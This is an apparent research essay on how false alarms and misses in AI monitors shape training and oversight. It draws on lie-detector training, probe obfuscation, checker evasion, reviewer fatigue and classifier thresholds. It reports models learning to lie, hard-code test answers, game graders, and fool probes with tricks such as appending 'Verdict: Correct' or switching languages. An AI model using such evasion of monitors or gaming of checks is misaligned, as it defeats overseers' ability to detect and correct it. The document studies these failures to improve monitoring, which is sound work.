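When a monitor helps set a model's reward, false alarms and misses both lower the reward for honesty relative to dishonesty, as Png's formula predicts. But experiments that separate the two suggest that a model learns misconduct more from misses, while from false alarms it mostly learns to change how its good work looks.

### Training with a lie detector

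Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each containing a question to an AI assistant about facts it has been given, a truthful answer, and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

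The experiment assumes that cheap reviewers prefer the lie if nothing alerts them to it, while expensive reviewers prefer the truth. A lie detector selects which answers go to the expensive reviewers. The detector is a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label most of the rest.

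An undetected lie earns 2 points, the truth earns 1, and a detected lie earns −1. Simulated reviewers pick one answer from each pair with odds based on these points, so they pick an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time.

The researchers trained Llama models on these choices in two ways. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses a reward model, trained on the reviewers' choices, to score the Llama model's own answers, so the Llama model can find wordings that aren't in the dataset. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only the fixed pairs, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely without the model generating any answers during training.

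GRPO also included a KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and training maximizes

reward − β × KL divergence

A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy, which in this experiment was mostly honest.

### What the models learned

GRPO models mostly told the truth when the detector's recall was above 90%. When recall was low, they lied in more than 85% of their answers. The switch came somewhere between 60% and 75%. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic recall, and the rate rose gradually as recall fell. Here are three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions:

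| Training method | Detector's recall in training | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. At about 70% recall, about 90% of answers were lies that got past the detector when β was below 0.05, and deception fell toward zero as β increased. At about 90% recall, β made much less difference.

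False alarms did not harm the models in this setup, because an expensive reviewer cleared every truthful answer that the detector flagged. They did, however, take up reviewers' time, which gives a developer a reason to raise the detector's threshold. With 60,000 truthful answers, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would spare reviewers 540 false alarms. But the detector's recall would fall from about 91% to about 68%, so with 60,000 lies in the data, about 13,800 more lies would go undetected.

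False alarms can therefore encourage deception indirectly. If the developer raises the detector's threshold to avoid them, the detector misses more lies, and the model learns from the misses. The developer would be more tempted to raise the threshold where lies are rare, since false alarms would then take up more of the reviewers' time.

### If nobody reviews the flags

Suppose a developer saves money by skipping the review and giving every flagged answer −1, whether or not it is true. The average rewards are then

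truth: 1 × (1 − FPR) − 1 × FPR = 1 − 2 × FPR

lie: 2 × (1 − TPR) − 1 × TPR = 2 − 3 × TPR

where FPR is the false positive rate and TPR is recall. Truth pays better when

3 × TPR − 2 × FPR > 1

This is an illustration based on the paper's rewards, not one of its results. If there are no false alarms, recall has to exceed one third. If the detector flags 25% of truthful answers, recall has to exceed one half. Applied to the thresholds that Cundy and Gleave report for their detector, the formula gives:

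| False positive rate | Recall | Average reward for truth | Average reward for a lie | Advantage of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 68% | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 91% | 0.98 | −0.73 | 1.71 |
| 25% | 99.8% | 0.50 | −0.99 | 1.49 |

Lowering the threshold helps at first, because the detector catches many more lies and flags few truthful answers. Lowering it further eventually backfires, because hardly any lies are left to catch and false alarms keep increasing.

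Cundy and Gleave ran a preliminary experiment with these rewards. At 80% to 90% recall, the models were mostly honest, as they had been with reviewers. Between 90% and 100% recall, deception rose again as false alarms became substantial, and one model trained at 95% recall lied much more than the others.

Average rewards can't explain that rise, since truthful answers still received far more reward than lies. The researchers suggest that false alarms reveal information about the detector. When reviewers clear every truthful answer, only lies get marked down, so the reward model can learn to mark down lying. When truthful answers lose points too, it has to learn what sets off the detector, and that may also reveal which lies will go undetected.

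If the detector caught every lie but also flagged many truthful answers, the model's best strategy would be to tell the truth in words that don't set off the detector. An honest model would then be evading the detector entirely because of false positives. The argument is sound for these rewards, but there is little experimental evidence for it.

### Why average recall misleads

The GRPO model trained using the detector with 57% recall lied in 93% of its answers, even though lying earned less on average than telling the truth. With reviewers clearing the false alarms, a truthful answer earned 1 point and a lie earned an average of 2 − 3 × 0.57, or 0.29.

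The average covers the lies in the dataset, but a model can learn to tell only the lies the detector misses. Suppose there are ten ways to word a lie, and the detector always catches seven and never catches the other three. Its recall is 70%, and the average lie earns −0.1. A model that tries many answers will eventually use one of the three wordings the detector misses, earn 2 points, and use that wording more often after the next update. By the end of training, the detector's recall on this model's lies could be close to zero.

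If the detector instead had the same 70% chance of catching every lie, no wording would be safer than another, and training would favor telling the truth. Both detectors would have the same recall in a test before training.

The GRPO models' lies were often evasive half-truths. One model was asked whether anyone had independently verified a company's environmental claims, and it replied that the claims came from public reports and needed no verification. The claims were fabricated, but the detector gave the reply a 0.06% chance of being a lie.

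High recall worked partly because it left few undetected lies in the data, so the reward model couldn't learn what those lies had in common. When the researchers gave the reward model the true scores instead of the reviewers' choices, GRPO needed a recall of about 75% to produce honest models, up from about 60%. Training with a more capable reward model may therefore require a better detector to produce honest models.

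Replacing the monitor after training may not restore recall. Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge in three of their coding runs, and that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same model's work.

### False alarms change the wording, misses change the work

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two errors directly. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to the program that checked the answers. Rejecting a correct answer corresponds to a false alarm, and accepting a wrong one to a miss. (The paper's labels are the other way around, because it counts a correct answer as a positive.)

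In the most extreme false-alarm condition, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost every correct answer failed at first, but the models found ways around the rule and then learned arithmetic, though more slowly. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both learned to evade a checker that had marked their correct answers wrong, which is the most direct evidence that false positives can teach a benign model evasion.

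Misses harmed the models' work more than false alarms did. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word and stopped improving early. When the accepted word was "python", they wrote code-like text with made-up results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an error-free checker.

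Again, the overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and the accuracy of models trained with it leveled off. A narrower version that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start of training but produced worse models, apparently because it pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

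False alarms and misses differ less when they are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed mathematically that training then improves a model if recall exceeds the false positive rate and makes it worse if recall is lower. This condition is easier to meet than the one for lies because a wrong answer that gets past their checker earns the same reward as a right one, whereas an undetected lie earns twice as much as the truth.

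In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models trained with 50% false alarms and 5% misses reached a peak score of 0.896 on programming tests. With the rates swapped, the peak score was 0.878. Those runs used a single random seed, and the paper says such differences don't establish that either error is generally preferable. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the most important factor is whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

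### Accepting more false alarms

In practice, a developer who wants fewer misses usually has to accept more false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. They tried three thresholds for a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on their coding task. Using the rewards from those runs, with honest attempts succeeding about 35% of the time, the average rewards work out as follows:

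| Recall | False positive rate | Average reward for honest attempts | Average reward for hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.8% | 1.53 | 3.11 |
| 51% | 9.6% | 1.26 | 1.97 |
| 88% | 39.7% | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Hacking gets more reward than honesty in every row, but its advantage shrinks from 1.58 points to 0.50 even though the probe wrongly penalizes four honest attempts in ten. The experiments fit this pattern, since penalties with low recall didn't reduce hacking at all and higher recall suppressed it more effectively.

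The table also suggests another remedy, which is to increase the reward a model gets from honest work. Without a monitor, 60% of the runs on easier programming problems ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the harder ones.

The same approach worked on a medical task in which models learned to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses. A probe with 18% recall and a 10.4% false positive rate made no difference. The researchers then lowered the threshold, which raised recall to 75% and the false positive rate to 48.1%. They also used easier questions and dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, which makes a false alarm less harmful because the model learns nothing from the flagged answer. Together, these changes reduced wrongful agreement by 22.4 percentage points and accuracy by 1.2 points.

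A monitor's penalty can only be raised so far before some training runs fail. When the researchers doubled the penalty and scaled it to the probe's score, 40% of the coding runs ended up producing only wrong answers.

### The Obfuscation Atlas

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lie detector can keep a model honest on a coding task where it can cheat. The model must write a Python function that passes a visible test. For example, a function that adds up the cubes of the first n odd numbers must return 28 when n is 2. The model can work out a general formula or write a function that always returns 28. Both approaches earn the reward, but hidden tests show which one the model used.

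The researchers trained a probe on examples of honest and deceptive chat, then subtracted a penalty from the reward when it detected deception. To find out how a model had escaped detection, they also ran the probe on the original model as it read the same text. There are four main outcomes:

| Outcome | Does the model cheat? | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
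| Honest | No | No flag | No flag |
| Blatant deception | Yes | Flag | Flag |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | No flag | Flag |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes, with text that fools the probe | No flag | No flag |

With the penalty, some models learned obfuscated policies. One Gemma model followed a hard-coded answer with repeated praise for itself, including "Verdict: Correct" and "Score: 100". Another argued that returning the expected value directly was common practice. A Llama model instead warned the user that its code was a hack to pass a single test.

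Larger penalties and stronger KL regularization produced more honest models. A KL coefficient of 0.1 reliably produced honest models, which performed about as well as models trained without an incentive to hard-code. The conference abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas* likewise says that sufficiently strong settings "reliably yield honest policies", but the abstract on the website of FAR.AI, the research group behind the paper, says only that they "can". No reviewer corrected the probe's false alarms, so honest code that looked deceptive to the probe would also have lost reward. Any false alarms didn't prevent models from being honest under those settings.

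These results fit Cundy and Gleave's finding that a strong KL penalty favors honesty. They also suggest that a weak penalty can be a poor compromise, because it pushes the model to find wording that fools the probe but isn't strong enough to stop the cheating.

### Detectors that fail without a penalty

Some developers might keep a detector out of training so that the model never learns to evade it. In the *Atlas* experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning still changed the models' activations enough that the detector, a probe, could stop recognizing deception, even with no penalty for setting it off. Running the probe on a saved copy of the original model can catch these cases, because the text still produces activations in the copy that the probe recognizes as deceptive.

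Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the penalty adds no pressure of its own to change activations. In this kind of training, the penalty is a number attached to a finished answer. The update makes answers with low penalties more likely, but it doesn't calculate how to change the activations to lower the probe's score.

Wong and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models first exploited weaknesses the probe had from the start. Once hacking was common, the models' activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. When the researchers dropped flagged answers instead of penalizing them, models still learned to hack but their activations did not shift this way, which suggests the penalty caused the shift.

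The different settings may explain the disagreement. Wong and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a hundredth of the value that reliably produced honest models in the *Atlas*. The same coefficient can have different effects in different setups, however. Running both experiments at several KL strengths, with and without a penalty, would show whether weak regularization explains the disagreement.

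## How does evasion by benign actors weaken the monitor?

A benign user who disguises a request hides nothing harmful, so the disguise can weaken a monitor only indirectly. This could happen in four ways. Evasive phrasing may stop being a warning sign once honest people use it too. The operator can no longer see what users do after they leave. Human reviewers who face many false flags may pay less attention to each one. If the operator retrains the monitor on behavior that has changed in response to it, the monitor may learn the wrong boundary between harmless and harmful requests.

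### When honest people use the same disguise

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and 60 of those 100 use evasive phrasing. The value of that phrasing as a warning sign then depends on how many honest people use it:

| Benign requests with evasive phrasing | All evasive requests | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 160 | 37.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,060 | 5.7% |
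| 2% | 20,058 | 0.3% |
| 60% | 600,000 | 0.01% |

If 0.1% of benign requests are evasive, a team with time to read 1,060 requests can check every evasive one, including all 60 that are malicious. If that share rises to 2% and malicious users change nothing, the same team would read about three of the 60 if it picked evasive requests at random.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds that an evasive request is malicious = odds that any request is malicious × (share of malicious requests that are evasive / share of benign requests that are evasive)

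The ratio in parentheses falls from 600 to 30 when benign evasion rises from 0.1% to 2%. At 60%, the ratio is 1 and the phrasing carries no information about whether a request is malicious. An operator can make up for some of the loss with other clues. Suppose new accounts send 20 times as large a share of malicious requests as of benign ones, whatever the phrasing. Then about 5.7% of evasive requests from new accounts would be malicious, even with benign evasion at 2%.

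False flags alone probably can't cause this much dilution. At the 0.38% false positive rate that Sharma and colleagues reported, a monitor would flag about 3,800 of every million benign requests. If users disguised all of those requests and no others, about 1.6% of evasive requests would be malicious. Lowering that share to 0.3% would take about five disguised requests for every false flag, so people would have to reuse disguises or copy them from each other, as TikTok users did with algospeak.

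Evasion by honest users weakens the monitor this way only if malicious users also use the same disguise. A sex educator's coded spelling doesn't make a disguised question about nerve agents harder to spot. A monitor that ignores phrasing and scores only the substance of a request isn't weakened this way, because it never used disguise as a clue.

A model's reasoning could also become less useful to a monitor. If a model has learned from false flags during training to repair faulty test files without saying so, its silence about an edit no longer helps a monitor identify cheating.

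### Deposits just under $10,000

The best-documented case of lawful people evading a monitor comes from banking. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, including smaller ones that exceed that total in a single day. Splitting a sum to prevent the report is a separate crime, called structuring. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,900 on two consecutive days commits it if the aim is to avoid the report, but not if that is simply what the shop took in.

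To prove the offense, the government must show that the depositor knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to get around it, but not that the depositor knew splitting deposits was illegal. The government can also seize the money, even if it came from a legal source, according to the IRS.

TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) is an audit of such seizures by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The auditors randomly sampled cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for seizing assets. They could determine the source of the money in 278 cases, and in 252 of them (91%) they found no evidence of an illegal source or other illegal activity. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of those 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million from people with no sign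 of any offense except structuring.

Including the tax cases, investigators who followed up on split deposits found another offense in 47 of 278 cases, or about one in six. This doesn't show how many people who split deposits are otherwise law-abiding, because the sample covers only cases that investigators chose to pursue, and some prosecutors' offices encouraged quick seizures based on the deposit pattern alone. Cases that uncovered drug money may also be missing from the sample because they were pursued under other laws. Still, investigators treated the pattern as a warning sign, and it mostly led them to ordinary businesses.

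Were these depositors reacting to false alarms? The audit reviewed records of 229 interviews from the wider sample. In 141 of them, the owner both knew that large cash transactions required a form and admitted to staying below the limit on purpose. The auditors grouped some of the explanations:

| Explanation | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Business reasons, such as buying inventory or limits in an insurance policy | 54 |
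| Wanting to keep transactions from the government | 39 |
| The hassle of forms, bank fees, personal safety, or advice from friends or bank staff | 30 |

Most of these people weren't reacting to a false alarm. Banks file a currency report for every large cash transaction without judging whether the money is suspicious, so the report isn't a false positive. Many depositors were avoiding paperwork or had reasons unrelated to the report. The closest cases are the 39 who wanted privacy from the government. One thought a large deposit could raise a "red flag", which sounds like fear of a false alarm. Others wanted to avoid a tax audit, and some of those may have had something to hide. TIGTA doesn't describe anyone who began splitting deposits after a wrongful investigation.

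The case therefore shows that people with lawful money will evade a monitor even when it only generates a form, but it provides little evidence about whether the monitor's mistakes cause the evasion.

Amateur evasion often fails. In 87 of 235 case files (37%), the customer split deposits within a single day and the bank reported them anyway, usually without the customer knowing. In 68 files, the customer also made transactions above $10,000, so those customers weren't consistently avoiding reports.

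The IRS stopped most seizures of lawfully earned money in October 2014. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

### Crying wolf

Banks also file suspicious activity reports based on their own judgment. The United States introduced these reports in 1996 because launderers knew the $10,000 rule and split their deposits to get around it. A bank that notices a series of deposits just below the limit can now report the pattern.

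Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled what happens when the government fines banks for failing to report money laundering but never for reporting innocent customers. In the model, a bank sees either a high or a low warning signal for each transaction. It can't pass the signal on, so the government only knows whether the bank filed a report. The bank will report even a low-signal transaction if

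fine × chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering × chance that a low-signal transaction is laundering > cost of filing a report

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. About 8.3% of high-signal transactions are then laundering, compared with 0.11% of low-signal ones. If a report costs $50 and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, the bank should report everything once the fine exceeds about $892,000. The share of reports that concern laundering then drops from 8.3% to 1%, the same as for transactions in general, so a report no longer tells investigators anything. (These inputs are invented, but real fines were much larger. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million.)

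In the model, raising fines from zero first increases prosecutions, because banks start to watch their customers and report the suspicious ones. If fines rise too far, banks report every transaction, which is as uninformative as reporting none, and prosecutions fall back to where they started. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that false alarms would also cost banks money.

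The evidence for this is suggestive. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of money laundered stayed roughly constant. In 2005, the Treasury agency that collects the reports complained of "defensive filing", meaning banks were reporting transactions whether or not they were suspicious. But these are national totals over a few years, and prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in priorities after the September 11 attacks in 2001.

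Better-controlled evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful reports as well as defensive ones, though the pressure in Italy may have been below the level at which the model predicts trouble.

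An AI company that fears blame for a missed attack has a similar incentive to flag too much. But its monitors usually produce a score, which it can pass to reviewers along with the flag. Reviewers can then start with the highest scores, so they lose much less information from over-flagging than the investigators in the model, who can't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one.

### Reviewers who stop looking closely

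Real reviewers also tire, unlike the investigators in the crying-wolf model, who stay alert while only the reports get worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents produce more activity than people can check. Repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can happen unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

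Reviewers can receive more reports than they can assess, even when many of the reports are correct. Meta told US Senator Chuck Grassley that in many countries, reports to the CyberTipline, a US clearinghouse for suspected child sexual exploitation, can arrive faster than police can assess them.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a tiring reviewer changes the best policy. An automated guard scored 125 actions by a coding agent, such as deleting files or deploying software, and escalated the riskier ones to a simulated human. The human made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability dropped by two percentage points with each review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would catch only one dangerous action in five from the 65th review onward. These were the results:

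| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating everything was less safe than letting the guard alone approve about a third of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire, and no human study has yet measured how quickly they do.

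The simulation also poorly represents a monitor that raises mostly false alarms. Two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, so most of the reviewer's workload came from correct escalations. The simulated reviewer gets equally tired from correct and false flags, whereas a real one may also stop trusting a monitor that is nearly always wrong, even when the workload is light.

Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a measure of it, the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. But the evidence it cites that sustained false positives worsen decisions is qualitative, from analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports.

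Some experimental evidence supports sending people fewer cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which escalating selected cases to humans, rather than having them review everything, improved the true positive rate by about 15% at a false positive rate of 1%. People who review every case can also overrule the monitor when it is right, so the gain may not have come from reducing reviewer fatigue.

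False flags add to reviewers' workload even if no one evades the monitor. A successful disguise reduces that workload because it prevents a flag. Benign evasion adds to it only if the monitor treats the disguise itself as suspicious. In the example with one million requests, sending every evasive request to a reviewer would produce about 1,000 false flags if 0.1% of benign requests were evasive, and about 20,000 if 2% were.

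### When honest users leave

A monitor can look better when benign users leave. In the earlier example with ten million requests, the monitor raised 95 correct flags and about 38,000 false ones. If the users behind half of the false flags left, about 19,000 false flags would remain and precision would double to about 0.5%. The monitor would still catch 95 of the 100 dangerous requests, and reviewers would have half as much to read.

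The best argument against the idea that benign evasion and exit weaken monitoring is that both improve the monitor's precision. The people most likely to leave are those the monitor most often mistakes for attackers, so the remaining users are easier to classify. Benign users who successfully disguise their activity also stop adding to the false flags. However, the operator can't tell from a drop in false flags whether the classifier has improved or its users have gone elsewhere.

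Benign users who leave a monitored service weaken the monitor when their departure also hides misconduct. One honest user who leaves removes only honest requests, but an organization that moves all its work to a model on its own machines also removes any future requests from dishonest employees or from intruders who get into employees' accounts. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model for one investigation, but if a company made such a switch permanent, the provider could no longer monitor any of these requests.

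When honest users leave a service, those who stay can also be worse off. Suppose a service gets 1,000 requests for help with penetration testing, of which ten are malicious. If users take 900 of the 990 honest requests elsewhere, the malicious share rises from 1% to 10%. The operator might sensibly respond by blocking more of these requests, which gives the remaining honest testers another reason to leave. Nobody appears to have documented this cycle at an AI company.

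### Retraining on changed behavior

Operators retrain monitors as behavior changes, and users then respond to the new version. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions under which this cycle stabilizes. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate makes a default more likely.

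Let θ stand for the settings of a classifier and D(θ) for the data that people produce once it is in use. Retraining picks the settings that work best on the data produced under the previous settings:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

The process has settled when retraining returns the settings already in use. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single such point if

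ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly people react, as the distance the data can move per unit of change in the settings. The loss is the penalty for prediction errors. γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and β is a limit on how fast its slope can change as the settings or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.2, a distance of 1 shrinks to at most 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008.

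If people react too strongly to a monitor, retraining it can go back and forth forever. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to monitoring. Suppose a monitor estimates the chance that a particular code word signals misconduct. While the estimate is below one half, only malicious users use the word. Once it reaches one half, they drop the word and only honest people use it. An operator who starts with a low estimate sees only misconduct and retrains the monitor to estimate 1. The next batch of data is entirely honest, so the operator retrains it to estimate 0, and the cycle repeats. Retraining never reaches the best fixed estimate, which is one half.

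The researchers also simulated loan applicants, using real credit data on 18,357 people. The applicants could adjust three of ten characteristics, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky without changing whether they would default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when adjustments were hard enough that applicants changed little, but failed to settle when adjustments were easy and applicants changed a lot. A gentler method, which moves the classifier one small step per round, also settled when applicants changed little. None of the tested values met the theorem's condition for this method, so retraining can settle even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

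Most modern monitors don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they are neural networks, whose loss generally doesn't have the simple bowl shape the theorem requires. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any one of the assumptions fails. Keeping some older data can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that training on the two most recent rounds of data, instead of only the latest, extends a similar guarantee to reactions about a third stronger, by that paper's measure. Using more than five rounds narrows that range again.

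A monitor can still perform badly after its settings have stabilized. Under the theorem's conditions, the stable settings are close to the best available when reactions to the monitor are weak, but "best" is judged on data that already include the disguises. If honest and malicious requests have come to look alike, even the best monitor will make many mistakes.

The theory also assumes correct labels. A bank eventually learns who defaulted, but an AI company may never learn whether a request that its monitor let through was malicious. Suppose, in the example with 2% benign evasion, that every evasive request gets past the monitor and the company labels them all harmless. The training data would then contain about 20,000 benign evasive requests and 60 malicious ones, all marked safe, and a monitor trained on it would learn to treat evasive phrasing as a sign of innocence. With correct labels,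 it would learn that an evasive request is still 30 times as likely to be malicious as the average request.

Monitors can learn new codes if someone correctly identifies enough examples. The bank reports introduced in 1996 similarly made the launderers' method of evasion a ground for suspicion. But once a monitor recognizes a code, it also flags the honest people who have adopted it, which gives them a reason to look for another.

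### Measuring the damage

Nobody appears to have measured whether evasion or exit by benign users causes any of these four effects in an AI monitor. The evidence for the loss of a warning sign is arithmetic and the banking parallel, and the evidence for exit is individual cases. The retraining results come from theory and simulated borrowers. Reviewer overload has the most direct evidence, including the escalation experiment, but that evidence doesn't isolate the effect of false flags on attention.

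AI companies could test two of the effects fairly cheaply. To check whether evasive phrasing is becoming a weaker sign of malice, a company could have experts label a random sample of evasive requests every few months. If the malicious share fell while the estimated number of malicious evasive requests held steady, the cause would be more evasion by honest users. To test reviewers, the company could add known cases of misconduct to their queues and vary the share of false flags among the other cases, keeping the total number of cases the same. If reviewers missed more of the planted cases when most of the other flags were false, the cause would be the monitor's inaccuracy and not just the workload.

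## Where should the threshold be set when those watched react to it?

Setting a threshold means deciding how many false flags one prevented miss is worth. Let p be the probability that a request is misconduct, C_f the cost of a false flag and C_m the cost of a miss. Flagging the request costs (1 − p) × C_f on average, because the flag does harm only if the request is benign. Letting it through costs p × C_m on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

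p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, the operator should flag any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being misconduct. Among requests right at that threshold, about 10,000 flags are false for each correct one, and together they do as much harm as the correct flag prevents.

This rule assumes that a false flag has no further effects. Suppose instead that each one causes evasion or exit with probability e, and that each such reaction costs the operator D in lost visibility. C_f then becomes C_f + e × D:

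p > (C_f + e × D) / (C_f + e × D + C_m)

With C_f = 1, C_m = 10,000, e = 0.1 and D = 50, the loss from a false flag is 6 instead of 1. This raises the threshold from about 0.0001 to about 0.0006, which is still very low.

These values are invented, and D = 50 is more pessimistic than it looks. If the lost visibility consists entirely of extra misses, then every 200 reactions, or 2,000 false flags, produce one miss. The earlier example with ten million requests had about 38,000 false flags, which would cause about 19 extra misses among its 100 dangerous requests. No published evidence suggests an effect that large.

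A small change in the threshold can still matter a lot to users, because many false flags may sit just above it. Suppose 30,000 of the 38,000 fall between the two thresholds, where the average chance of misconduct is 0.03%. Raising the threshold would remove those false flags but let through about nine additional dangerous requests, at a cost of 90,000. Without the reaction, the false flags cost only 30,000, so the operator should keep the lower threshold. The reaction raises their cost to 180,000, which makes the higher threshold better.

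The value of e probably also changes with the threshold. In the earlier example of a one-minute disguise and a 30-minute loss, disguise starts to save time at a flag rate of 3.3%. Tightening a monitor so that the flag rate for chemists rises from 3% to 4% could therefore cause much more evasion than a rise from 1% to 2%.

### If a miss would be catastrophic

A developer worried about biological weapons might set C_m to ten million. The threshold then falls to one in ten million without the reaction and six in ten million with it. In the example, the average request had a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, so the monitor would have to flag every request it couldn't show to be far safer than average. On these numbers, a developer who fears a catastrophe should accept many false positives, even though some users will evade or leave.

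But that calculation raised C_m a thousandfold and left D at 50. If 200 reactions still produce one miss, and a miss is now a catastrophe, D has to rise to 50,000. The threshold is then about 0.0005, or 5,000 times higher than without the reaction. More generally, if each reaction causes d extra misses, the threshold shouldn't fall below

e × d / (1 + e × d)

however costly a miss is. Nobody has measured d. It may be close to zero if the people who evade or leave have nothing to do with the danger. Still, the size of the catastrophe isn't a reason to ignore the reaction, because it makes extra misses more costly too.

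C_m should also include only the harm that a flag prevents, which can be small when an attacker has alternatives. For example, every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration exploit from the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing when a monitor misses a request like that.

Persistent attackers also reduce the value of a flag. If nine in ten of them eventually get the same help by rewording their requests, a flag prevents only a tenth of the harm. In the original example, this effectively lowers C_m to 1,000 and raises the threshold to about 0.6%.

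### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin, the band of probably benign requests it blocks on purpose, much larger than for any earlier model, partly to miss fewer harmful requests.

Another was protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior. With a wide margin, a minor jailbreak may get past the classifier but unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. At the end of June, Anthropic categorized all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor.

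Anthropic also wanted to release the model sooner. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and the company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The threshold rule has no term for the harm of delaying release. The broad classifier restricted users who ask about biology, but waiting would have delayed access for everyone.

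Attackers' reactions can also favor a wide margin. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic apologized for the hidden safeguard on building frontier models and explained that "visible safeguards can be probed" and so have to be robust. Hidden safeguards could be narrower and raise very few false positives. The operator therefore has a reason to flag more when attackers test the boundary, but a reason to flag less when honest users evade or leave.

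Anthropic's posts about the margin acknowledge that false positives frustrate legitimate users, but they don't discuss whether those users might evade the classifiers or leave. In the rule's terms, the company counts C_f but not e × D.

### Fewer flags from a better classifier

Anthropic's August 2026 biology update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, and it seems to have combined a looser threshold with a better classifier.

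The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described benign uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts for feedback, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. If Fable 5 had been sending 95% of biology queries to a weaker model, an 85% cut would lower that share to about 14%.

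It is unclear how much of this came from better discrimination. Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at distinguishing benign queries from dual-use ones, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving so that the classifier allows more. Moving the boundary alone would reduce fallbacks and increase misses. The text of the announcement gives no figure for misses, only the company's statement that it verified the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content and dual-use research.

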